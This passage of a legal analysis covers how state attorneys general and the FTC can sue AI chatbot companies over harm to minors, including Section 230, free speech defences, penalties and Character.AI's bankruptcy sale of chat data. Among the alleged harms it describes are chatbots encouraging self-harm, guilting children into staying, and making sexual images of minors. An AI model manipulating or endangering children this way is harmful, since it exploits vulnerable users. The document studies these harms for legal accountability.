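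The argument that the user is the author of the output is weak when a child asks an open question. A girl who types "how do I stop feeling hungry" did not write the starvation diet the chatbot gives her. Even if she and the company are joint authors of the reply, Section 230 does not protect the company if it contributed the part that makes the reply unlawful.

Most of the argument will be about four appeals court decisions. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a website required people looking for a room to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 didn't protect the site for those answers, which allegedly broke housing law, because the site had helped develop them. Section 230 did cover an open box where users could write freely. A chatbot company will compare its prompt window to that box, but a chatbot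 also writes replies. Roommates.com won the case in 2012 because the court decided that housing law didn't cover the choice of a roommate.

The FTC's case against Accusearch, which sold private phone records, depended partly on who had supplied the records, and Accusearch blamed outside researchers. The Tenth Circuit ruled in 2009 that a service is responsible for unlawful content if it specifically encourages what makes the content unlawful. This test would help a state that could show a company had told its chatbot to sound hurt whenever a child tried to leave. If a company had instead trained its chatbot to refuse requests about self-harm, the test would favor the company, because occasional failures to refuse would be hard to call encouragement.

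*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) is about the second condition. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed, and three young men died in a crash at over 100 miles per hour soon after one of them opened it. Parents argued that the filter encouraged speeding. The Ninth Circuit let them sue because their claim concerned how Snap had designed its product and didn't depend on anything a user had published.

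TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of a choking "challenge" to a ten-year-old, who died attempting it. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, even though someone else had made the video. The Second Circuit had protected Facebook's recommendations in 2019 (Crowell & Moring, *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, 2026), so the courts disagree about algorithms that select other people's posts. A court that follows *Anderson* should find it easier to treat a chatbot's output as the company's own speech, because the chatbot generates the words itself.

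### Characters and pictures that users request

Users write many of the characters on Character.AI. They may supply a name, a personality and an opening line, and the company's model writes the replies. Section 230 probably protects the company from a claim about the opening line. It's harder to blame the user for a later reply, particularly if the character's instructions said nothing about the subject. But if a user told a character to urge people to starve themselves, the company could argue that its model only did what the user asked.

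A state should therefore obtain the instructions behind each harmful character. Its best evidence will be conversations in which nothing the user wrote explains the character's reply.

Image generators raise a similar problem, because a user has to upload a photograph and ask for the change, but the company's software makes the picture. Three teenagers from Tennessee have sued xAI, alleging that Grok turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors*, thinks the case could test the limits of Section 230.

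Private plaintiffs may face other obstacles first. KQED reports that the two sides in a class action over Grok deepfakes have disputed whether the company's updated terms of service bound users. One advantage of a state suit is that the attorney general has not agreed to those terms.

### Rulings on generative AI

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's own reply. In February, Baughman knew of no court that had explicitly extended the law to generative AI output, and in August Crowell & Moring still wrote that courts had yet to tackle the issue. The rulings so far are about companies that used AI to handle other people's content.

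In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in Northern California held that X kept its Section 230 protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. But in *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), the same court left open, as a question of fact, whether Meta had contributed enough to advertisements through its advertising tools to lose that protection.

Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the judge in *Bouck* had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage, and that other courts don't have to follow the decision. Even so, lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson see judges becoming more reluctant to dismiss AI cases early under Section 230.

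A ruling against LiveRamp, a data company that sells profiles of people, could also help states. The court said the Section 230 defence fails when a company "contributes to or shapes" the content. The law professor Eric Goldman criticises that wording in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026). His objection is reasonable, because nearly every online service shapes its content somehow, and a test that loose would leave little of Section 230.

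Chatbot companies have been slow to test whether Section 230 protects them. Character Technologies didn't raise it against the Florida mother who sued the company in 2024, and an expert told Fortune (2025) that this was "kind of a recognition" that the defence would probably fail. OpenAI didn't rely on Section 230 either when it defeated a defamation suit by the radio host Mark Walters in 2025.

### Lessons from the social media suits

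States that sue social media companies have had to argue against Section 230 defences for years. Massachusetts won one of the most useful rulings on 10 April 2026, when its highest court unanimously let the state's suit against Meta proceed, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026). The court held that the state was suing over Meta's own conduct in designing Instagram to exploit children's vulnerabilities and misleading people about its safety.

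Goldman's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) accuses the court of interpreting the statute from scratch after more than a thousand earlier decisions. The defence also delayed Massachusetts's case, even though Meta lost. The state sued in October 2023, and its highest court heard Meta's Section 230 appeal before any trial.

California judges have mostly agreed with Massachusetts. One tentatively refused to dismiss California's suit over TikTok's addictive features (Bloomberg Law, *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge*, 2026). Another rejected the Section 230 defence again in November 2025 and sent three injury cases to trial (Atkins, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*, 2025).

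Judge Gonzalez Rogers was more cautious in the states' federal case against Meta. In October 2024 she let the deception claims proceed but held that Section 230 barred parts of the unfairness claims, because some of the challenged features published users' content. A chatbot's features mostly deliver the company's own text, so that ruling would help a chatbot company less.

Deception claims can also fail if the safety promise is vague. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit let a family sue Yolo, an anonymous messaging app that had promised to unmask and ban bullies but allegedly never did. The next year the court rejected a claim based on Grindr's promise of a "safe and secure environment", which it treated as a general description of how the dating app moderated its users. In September 2026 a federal judge dismissed claims that Google falsely advertised its app store as safe when it carried scam apps,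 although the plaintiffs may amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*.

Grindr and Google were describing services where other people caused the harm. A company that calls its own chatbot safe is describing its own software, so Section 230 should be less of a problem. A state should still put the company's most specific promises first.

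### Whether a chatbot's reply is speech

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida mother's wrongful death suit, Character Technologies instead raised a First Amendment defence. A federal judge rejected that defence on 21 May 2025 and kept Google in the case, according to *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (Campbell, 2025).

The ruling was narrow. Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but at that early stage she wasn't prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She let the product liability claims proceed only where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

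No later ruling appears to have answered the question. It has come up in the suits over the Florida State University shooting, where a widow argues that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* predicts that OpenAI will use the same defence against the states.

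OpenAI's best precedent may be *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that games are speech and that children have First Amendment rights too. The Court also found the state's studies unpersuasive, since they showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression. An attorney general who relied mainly on a survey of lonely teenagers would have the same difficulty proving causation.

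In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court added that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected editing. In Techdirt, Keith Fentonmiller relies on both cases to argue that language models are "legally indistinguishable" from video games and social media.

That goes too far, because people write a video game's story, but nobody at a chatbot company chose the sentence telling a particular child to cut herself. The Court in *Moody* also did not decide whether the First Amendment protects algorithms that respond only to what users do. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a concurrence when an algorithm goes beyond carrying out a human editorial choice, as Crowell & Moring note. Florida has argued that curation is expressive only when it reflects an expressive choice, according to MLex's *Florida opposes judgment against state social media law* (2026).

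But AI companies write detailed instructions about their chatbots' personality and values, which looks a lot like editing. Users also have their own interest in reading the answers. A state should prepare in case courts treat most chatbot replies as protected speech.

### Advertisements and age checks

Even if they do, the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. The Supreme Court has held since the 1970s that commercial speech, meaning speech that proposes a sale or promotes a product, has no protection if it is misleading. Truthful advertising has only limited protection.

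A company may respond that some of its statements weren't advertising. An interview in which Sam Altman discusses the risks of AI is part of a public debate, and a judge would be right to hesitate before punishing him for it. It is safer for the state to rely on statements that help sell the product, such as OpenAI's claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", which the Florida Attorney General quotes.

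Age checks raise a different free speech problem, because they can deter people who have a right to use a product. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify that visitors are adults. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, a moderately demanding test, because minors have no right to that material and the burden on adults was incidental. A state could cite the decision to defend requiring an age check before a chatbot engages in sexual role-play. The decision gives much weaker support for age checks on homework help, which minors have a right to receive.

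Texas has gone further with a law that requires age checks for app stores. A federal judge blocked it in December 2025, but the Fifth Circuit suspended his order. In its opinion, reprinted in the *Appendix to Emergency Application for Vacatur* (2026), the appeals court noted that a minor who downloads an app agrees to terms about personal data, and that commercial speech has only "a limited measure of protection". In June 2026, the challengers asked the Supreme Court to restore the block. If other courts accept the Fifth Circuit's approach, states will find it easier to defend age checks on ordinary chatbots.

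### Which claims are most exposed

This table ranks the main claims against a chatbot company from safest to riskiest.

| Claim | Section 230 risk | Free speech risk |
|---|---|---|
| False safety advertising | Low if the company is describing its own chatbot | Very low |
| Data practices | Low, because the company's duties don't depend on publishing anything | Low |
| Design features | Moderate, and higher if the feature delivers other users' content | Moderate |
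| Content of replies | Unsettled, and highest for characters that users write | High |

Data claims are nearly as safe as advertising claims. The company's main free speech precedent would be *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's limits on using doctors' prescription records for marketing. But Vermont's law singled out particular users and purposes. A rule that companies must ask parents before keeping a ten-year-old's chats is much easier to defend.

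The risk from these defences varies a good deal among design features. A missing parental alert has little to do with expression. If a chatbot regularly says "I'll miss you" when a child logs off, that is both a design feature and speech, and the company will emphasise that it is speech.

Claims about the content of replies are the riskiest because courts have often protected dangerous words. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher of a mushroom guide after two readers who relied on it were poisoned and needed liver transplants. The court distinguished the book's ideas from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. If a state sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's replies, OpenAI would compare ChatGPT to the book, and the state would compare it to the charts.

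Courts disagree about whether a state can punish someone for encouraging suicide. Minnesota's highest court ruled in 2014 that the state could punish someone for assisting a suicide with words, but not for merely encouraging one. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself. A state therefore has a better chance of overcoming a free speech defence if an AI product's reply gave a child a suicide method than if it agreed that life was hopeless.

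### When the remedy goes too far

Florida's suit against OpenAI shows how a state could win on liability and still not get the order it wants. In June, the Florida Attorney General asked the court to bar OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and from collecting young children's data without parental consent, but didn't ask it to keep minors off ChatGPT.

The attorney general, James Uthmeier, summarised what he wanted from the September motion in a video that Stan quotes: "Stop calling it safe. Stop pretending it's human. Stop selling it to kids."

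If Florida proves that OpenAI misled people about safety, a judge can forbid the misleading claims without much constitutional difficulty. An order against ChatGPT's use of the first person is riskier, because the judge would be dictating how ChatGPT's sentences are phrased. The ban on minors using ChatGPT is riskier still, because it would block even harmless uses, such as a 17-year-old asking about the French Revolution.

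The Supreme Court held in *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994) that even an injunction that applies regardless of what people say may burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest. If Florida proves that OpenAI lied about its parental alerts, the judge could order OpenAI to fix the alerts or stop advertising them. A ban on all minors would go far beyond correcting the lie. Florida also wants the ban before trial, when no court has found that OpenAI broke the law.

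Florida does have some support from litigation over its social media law, which bans children under 14 from certain platforms and requires parental consent for 14- and 15-year-olds. In June 2025 Judge Mark Walker blocked much of the law as "an extraordinarily blunt instrument" (Bloomberg Law, *Florida’s Teen Social Media Ban Gets Blocked Temporarily*). Two months later he refused to order children off Snapchat because he thought the law was probably unconstitutional (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court*, 2025). But that November a federal appeals court let Florida enforce the law (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Teen Social Media Limits Revived in Free Speech Lawsuit*, 2025).

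The ChatGPT request is broader than the social media law because it includes 16- and 17-year-olds, whom that law does not restrict. The restriction would also come from one judge instead of the legislature. Florida would have a better chance if it asked for the social media law's age limits. An order against admitting children under 13 would be even easier to defend, because OpenAI's terms already exclude them.

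Judges are more comfortable with narrow orders. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep one man's account suspended until a further hearing, without restricting anyone else's use of ChatGPT. The man's ex-girlfriend had alleged that he used ChatGPT to harass her (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)).

### The invented app's defences

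The attorney general should lead with the "safe for teens" advertisement. The company wrote those words to promote its own product, so neither defence helps it much. The company may compare the advertisement to Grindr's vague promise, but in that case Grindr's users caused the danger. The COPPA claim should come next, even though it covers far fewer children.

The unfairness claim needs careful wording. If the state alleges that the chatbot told 30 children to hurt themselves, the company will argue about who wrote the replies and whether the First Amendment protects them. The state should focus instead on the company's failure to interrupt the flagged conversations, which would make the case more like *Lemmon*. A judge might still say the words caused the injury, so the state can't count on avoiding the free speech argument altogether.

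Suppose eight of the 30 chats involved characters written by other users, and in three of those the user who wrote the character had told it to encourage self-harm. Section 230 is most likely to protect the company in those three chats, and the state can drop them without weakening its case much. It should keep the other five, because the users' instructions don't explain the replies.

The picture tool is a harder case because the boy supplied both the photograph and the request. The state should focus on the company's decision to offer minors a tool that would digitally undress a classmate.

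The attorney general should also not ask the court to ban minors from the app. An order requiring a crisis message in flagged chats would not affect other conversations, and the company would struggle to argue that displaying a hotline number seriously burdens its free speech.

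## Choosing remedies and collecting them

When the FTC wins a case, it can usually get an order that changes the company's behaviour, but it often can't get money. States can ask for huge penalties, but courts seldom award the maximum, and a small company may be unable to pay.

### What the FTC can get

The FTC can order a company to stop a practice after a hearing before an administrative judge, or it can ask a federal court for an injunction. Most companies settle and accept a consent order, which commonly lasts 20 years.

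A first violation of Section 5 generally carries no civil penalty. A company that falsely advertised its chatbot as safe for children and stopped when the FTC objected might pay nothing.

For decades the FTC used Section 13(b) of the FTC Act to recover money from companies. The section lets the FTC ask a court for a permanent injunction, and courts had agreed that they could also order the company to return the money it had taken. Scott Tucker, a payday lender ordered to pay $1.27 billion, challenged that reading. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously agreed with him that Section 13(b) authorises injunctions but not payments. The House of Representatives passed a bill to restore the power a few months later, but the Senate did not.

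The FTC can still seek refunds and damages under Section 19 of the Act. If a company broke one of the agency's rules, the FTC can go straight to court. If the company broke only Section 5, the agency must first win an administrative case, wait for any appeals to end, and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This can take years, and even then a refund does little for a child who used a free app.

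Civil penalties are available when a company:

- knowingly breaks an FTC rule, such as the COPPA Rule
- breaks an FTC order that already binds it
- knows that the FTC has condemned the same practice in a litigated case against someone else

In January 2025 the FTC set the maximum civil penalty at $53,088 per violation, and the money goes to the US Treasury. The FTC cannot use the last route against chatbot companies until it has litigated a chatbot case to a final decision.

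Breaking an order can be expensive. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion over claims that it had violated a 2012 privacy order. Meta and Snap, two of the companies in the FTC's chatbot study, still operate under privacy orders. Such orders wouldn't cover a chatbot's recommendation of a starvation diet, but they might cover a false statement about who can read a teenager's chats.

For a company with no order against it, the first settlement is mainly a warning, so the FTC should write terms precise enough that it can prove a breach later. For example, the settlement could require the company to "display a crisis hotline within one reply of a self-harm flag" rather than "take reasonable steps to protect minors," which the parties could argue about for years.

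### State penalties for the invented app

Most state UDAP laws allow civil penalties for a first violation. The table applies four states' limits to the invented companion app, counting one violation for each of its 60,000 users under 18. It adds the federal limit for the 5,000 users under 13.

| Law | Maximum per violation | Violations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | $2,000 | 60,000 | $120 million |
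| New Mexico | $5,000 | 60,000 | $300 million |
| Florida | $10,000 | 60,000 | $600 million |
| Oregon | $25,000 | 60,000 | $1.5 billion |
| COPPA | $53,088 | 5,000 | about $265 million |

The same conduct could cost the company more than twelve times as much in Oregon as in Kentucky. All four states impose these penalties only for willful violations, but Florida and Oregon treat a violation as willful if the company should have known its conduct was illegal.

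The attorney general can't collect the COPPA sum, because only the federal government can seek civil penalties under that law. The maximum would also fall to about $3.2 million if the government could prove only that the company knew the ages of the 60 children whose chats employees had read.

### What counts as one violation

Statutes usually give a maximum per violation without explaining how to count violations. For the "safe for teens" advertisement, Florida's $10,000 limit could produce any of these ceilings:

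- $10,000, if the advertisement is one violation
- $90 million, if 9,000 minors joined while it was running and each counts once
- $600 million, if every user under 18 counts
- $20 billion, if people saw the advertisement two million times and each viewing counts

The company will argue for the first and the state for one of the others. The second seems fairest for a deception claim, because the advertisement could hardly have misled parents whose children had joined before it appeared. Violations under the unfairness claim need to be counted separately. If each of the 30 chats that encouraged self-harm is one violation, the maximum penalty for that claim is only $300,000, even though those chats are the most serious part of the case.

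California's case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants shows how courts can set penalties when there are many violations. The trial judge counted about 275,000 misleading communications and imposed a $1,250 penalty for each, half the legal maximum, for a total of $344 million. In 2022 an appeals court cut the total to $302 million by removing the penalties for sales conversations, because the state hadn't proved what the salespeople said. A state that seeks a penalty for each harmful chat will probably need transcripts to prove what the chatbot said.

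Judges also have good reasons to set penalties below the maximum. The FTC Act requires them to consider the company's culpability, its past conduct, its ability to pay and the penalty's effect on its business, and state courts weigh similar factors. The Constitution's ban on excessive fines also rules out a penalty grossly disproportionate to the offence. A $600 million penalty against a small developer would probably violate that ban if no child had been hurt.

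Oregon's demand against OpenAI looks like a calculation of this kind. Attorney General Dan Rayfield is seeking $2.035 billion, according to Duncan, which is exactly 81,400 times the state's $25,000 maximum per violation. Oregon has about a quarter of a million residents aged 13 to 17, so 81,400 would be a plausible number of teenage ChatGPT users, although the state could also have combined several kinds of violation. Oregon will have to justify both the count and the use of the maximum for each violation.

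### New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico has taken a child safety case against a technology company through trial. The case is about social media, but the state used the same kind of statute, and some of the same kinds of evidence, that states are now using against chatbot companies.

New Mexico Attorney General Raúl Torrez sued Meta in 2023 after investigators created a profile for an invented 13-year-old girl. Torrez said that sexual content and solicitations from predators soon flooded the account, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). The state claimed that Meta had misled the public about safety and unconscionably exploited children's vulnerabilities. At trial, jurors also saw internal documents and heard from former employees. Meta argued that it tells users that some harmful material gets past its safeguards.

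In March 2026 the jury found that Meta had willfully violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act and set the penalties at $375 million, which equals 75,000 violations at the $5,000 maximum. One juror later said the jury had compromised on how many teenagers were affected but chosen the maximum penalty for each. The total was less than Meta earns in a day and less than a fifth of what the state wanted.

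Judge Bryan Biedscheid then decided the state's separate public nuisance claim without the jury. On 6 August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, according to the Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). He found that Meta's platforms were a "significant contributing factor" in the mental health crisis among the state's young people. The money goes into a fund, with $420 million for treatment and the rest for work such as prevention and screening.

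The fund may help New Mexico's children more than the penalty does, because it pays for care, but it was also harder to justify in court. The jury could penalise Meta for misleading people without deciding what had made any teenager ill, whereas the judge had to find that the platforms contributed to a statewide crisis. The states that have sued OpenAI for public nuisance will also have to show that its product contributed to widespread harm, though the product is much newer and there is much less research on it.

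The order includes several changes to Facebook and Instagram in New Mexico. Meta must:

- keep improving its age checks and try to build a model within two years that better identifies children under 13
- make it easier to report underage users
- help create a portal where school administrators can flag accounts they suspect belong to children under 13
- delete certain accounts and their users' personal data, according to Lopez (2026), in *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay*

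Sinkewicz (2026), in *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*, reports that the safety measures will run for five years.

Torrez also wanted changes to Meta's recommendation systems. Biedscheid refused because an order about algorithms could conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment. He also did not require Meta to stop supporting end-to-end encryption on Facebook. Meta said it would appeal, so the $942 million total could still change.

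### The multistate settlement with Meta

Later that month, Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion over ten years to settle the 29 states' joint suit. *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Meta had faced up to $200 billion in penalties.

The states gave up the chance of a larger sum, but they got changes that New Mexico's judge would not have ordered. Minors will have a two-hour daily limit on Facebook and Instagram, blocks at night and restrictions during school. Meta also agreed to verify ages better, moderate children's content more heavily and limit features that encourage young people to compare themselves with others. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, called the terms "well beyond what any court has ordered or is likely to order."

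Weiser helped negotiate the deal and had an interest in praising it, but the New Mexico ruling supports the claim. A company can agree to restrictions that would raise serious constitutional problems if a judge imposed them. A settlement may therefore be a better option than a court victory for an attorney general who cares most about changing a chatbot.

The time limit binds Meta for up to five years, but if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube adopt similar rules, Meta's limit drops to one hour and lasts ten years. This unusual condition gives Meta less reason to fear that teenagers will move to a rival. States could offer OpenAI a similar arrangement, since the company says it wants rules for the whole industry.

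The settlement's main terms do not mention AI characters, the chatbots that Meta offers on its apps. The time limits may indirectly restrict a teenager's use of these characters through Instagram, but a two-hour limit doesn't affect what a character tells a 14-year-old in the first ten minutes. A state worried about those conversations shouldn't assume that the settlement has dealt with them.

### Orders that change the product

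**Age checks.** An order works better if it sets a result and a way to measure it, because a company told only to "verify age" may just add another box for children to tick. For example, the state could have testers create 200 accounts that behave like a 12-year-old's, and require the company to identify at least 180 of them as children's within a week. The order should also stop the company from using the age data for anything else.

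**Outside audits.** The FTC's privacy orders often require an independent assessor to examine the company every two years. These assessments can miss a great deal. Facebook's assessor, PwC, reported in 2017 that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. The next year, the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data about tens of millions of Facebook users.

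An auditor of a chatbot should therefore test the chatbot instead of just reading the company's policies, and should repeat the tests after every major update. The auditor should keep the prompts secret, or the company could train the chatbot to pass.

**Deleting data and models.** Other companies besides Weight Watchers have had to destroy what they built with improperly obtained data. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete the face recognition models it had built with its users' photos. In 2023 Rite Aid accepted a similar term, along with a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance in its stores.

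All three companies settled, so none of these cases shows that a court would order the same thing over a company's objection. The models were also fairly specialised. A large language model may have been trained on trillions of words, of which children's chats are a tiny part, and destroying it would take the product away from its other users. A judge might prefer to order the company to delete only the version adjusted using those chats and return to an earlier one. That is possible only if the company has kept records of which data went into which version, so investigators should ask for those records early.

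### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies entered bankruptcy in October 2026 with Kentucky's lawsuit pending and other states still investigating. It had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. Section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code makes an exception for governments enforcing their police or regulatory powers, which normally include consumer protection. Kentucky can therefore continue its case, ask for an injunction and have the court set a penalty. But it can't seize the company's money to collect that penalty and has to wait with the other creditors. In a liquidation, penalties that don't compensate anyone for a loss are generally paid after ordinary debts.

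Kentucky is also seeking disgorgement, which would make the company give up money it made by breaking the law (State AG Report, *Kentucky AG moves to shut down unsafe AI chats*). A claim to repay consumers might rank higher than a penalty, so a state should plead one if it can show what families paid. The bankruptcy doesn't ordinarily protect the company's two founders, whom Kentucky also sued. The state may have a better chance of collecting from them if it can prove they were personally responsible.

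#### The states' conditions

The other states had been negotiating with the company but "could not reach agreement" before it filed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). On 14 October, 40 attorneys general filed a notice telling the court and potential buyers what they expected. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, counted nine conditions, which included:

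- age checks that don't rely only on the birth date a user enters
- limits on minors' open-ended chats
- removal of characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers
- safeguards for users in crisis
- no training on chats beyond what users and parents validly agreed to
- a chance for every user to delete their data before a sale

These nine conditions are close to what the states might have won after years of litigation. But a notice does not bind a buyer, and the company was in a hurry. The 48-page contract it drafted for buyers contained none of the conditions, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

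The company also wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of other people's claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer would then probably not have to pay for what Character.AI did to children in 2024, but it would still have to obey consumer protection law in running the app. If a state wants the buyer to keep particular safeguards, the state should get them written into the order approving the sale.

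#### The dispute over users' chats

The records include the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, of which more than 2.1 million belong to people who gave an age under 18. Some come with risk scores the company assigned to users it had flagged. Someone who obtained a list of teenagers who have talked about suicide, with their IP addresses, could use it for blackmail or to sell them things when they are most vulnerable.

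At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on how a sale would affect users, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026). The ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, must report before any sale goes ahead, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as its opening bidder for the app and the user data, at $10 million. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the bidder had existed for one day and that its contract named no parent company or investors. On 20 November the states objected that the buyer could ignore the privacy policy and users' requests to delete their data. They quoted the policy's statement that "We do not sell personal information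 for monetary consideration."

That sentence may help them less than it seems to. Bankruptcy law gives data extra protection if the company promised not to transfer it, but many privacy policies let data pass to a new owner if the business is sold. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called Character.AI's policy "ambiguous". The states could reply that ambiguity should count against the company that wrote the policy, especially when many of its readers were children.

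The states also want the court to exclude models trained on the most sensitive data, citing the FTC's deletion orders. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models. The company told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from, so the court could check. But at the rate the company was losing money, a two-month delay could use up about $17 million that might otherwise go to creditors, including any families with claims.

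#### The latest ruling

Judge Brendan Shannon has mostly let the sale proceed. He overruled objections to the bidding rules. On 24 November he approved Smirks and Pangs as the lead bidder, after the company disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was backing it. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office and the ombudsman had by then withdrawn their objections to the choice of bidder.

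Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney won a separate licence to some of the technology for $20 million. Together the two bids are worth roughly what the company would lose in six months. As of 5 December, the judge had not ruled on the sale itself and planned to hear the parties on 7 and 8 December.

The company announced the result in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) and said that no under-18 users' accounts or data will go to Smirks and Pangs. That would address one of the states' biggest concerns, but only for children whose ages the company has recorded correctly. The states believe it misclassified many minors as adults because it had no adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025. If a 13-year-old claimed to be 20, her chats could still go to the new owner.

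Deleting all the children's records that the company still has would protect the children's privacy but could destroy evidence that Kentucky needs. The court could have a copy of the relevant chats sealed for the lawsuit and order the company to delete the rest.

The 23andMe bankruptcy suggests how the dispute might end. In 2025 a court approved the sale of the genetic testing company, including data on about 13 million customers. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, several states had wanted each customer's express consent, but they agreed not to oppose the sale in return for safeguards, including a permanent right to delete genetic data. The buyer was an institute controlled by 23andMe's founder. The states know far less about Smirks and Pangs, so they have more reason to insist on conditions that a court can enforce.

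### What to ask for in the invented case

Suppose the company behind the invented app has $6 million in the bank and earns $4 million a year. The attorney general could announce a $600 million claim, but the company would probably file for bankruptcy, and the chats of 60,000 young people would go up for sale.

The state's first priority should be fixing the product. It should ask for an order that requires the crisis message in flagged chats and makes the company pay outside testers to check every three months that the message appears. The order should also require an age check and make the company delete the data it illegally collected from children under 13 and any model version it adjusted using that data. The terms should bind any later owner of the app.

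The attorney general could count the 9,000 minors who joined while the advertisement was running and accept a penalty of $300 for each. The total of $2.7 million, or 3% of the $90 million ceiling, would hurt the company without closing it. The settlement could also include a much larger judgment that the state suspends as long as the company has told the truth about its finances. If the state later found that the owners had moved another $10 million out of the company before the negotiations, the full amount would become due.

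## What dedicated AI rules add

Oregon sued OpenAI in November 2026, six weeks before its law on companion chatbots was due to take effect. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska had sued in October, and their chatbot laws also start only in 2027, so all four states relied mainly on older statutes. Arizona's attorney general also sued OpenAI, although the state had no chatbot law. Its governor vetoed one in mid-2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

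By September, twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine, including Connecticut's SB 5, take effect in 2027. Common themes include telling users that they are talking to a machine, responding to talk of suicide, protecting minors and stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. The laws differ a good deal in which products they cover and what they require.

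California and New York have since gone further. On 10 September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed 13 bills to protect children online (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). One of them, SB 1119, is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Newsom also signed a ban on chatbot toys that day. On 28 October, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a ban on a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for minors (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

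| Law | Starts | Who it protects | Who can sue | What they can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | November 2025 | All users | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | All users, with extra duties toward known minors | Anyone injured | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York S. 9051-B | 1 January 2027 | Under 18 | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages and profits |
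| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | All users, with extra duties toward minors | Attorney general and anyone injured | Civil penalties for the state; damages for individuals, which a court can increase up to threefold within a $25,000 cap |
| California SB 867 (toys) | Probably 1 January 2027, until 2031 | Under 16 | Anyone injured | Same as SB 243 |
| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Under 18 | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm | Up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one; actual damages for children |

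Oregon's law also starts on 1 January 2027, and WashU Law lists 1 July 2027 for those of Idaho and Nebraska.

### Which products count

General consumer law covers any product in trade or commerce, but a law written for chatbots has to define "chatbot", and companies will argue over the definition.

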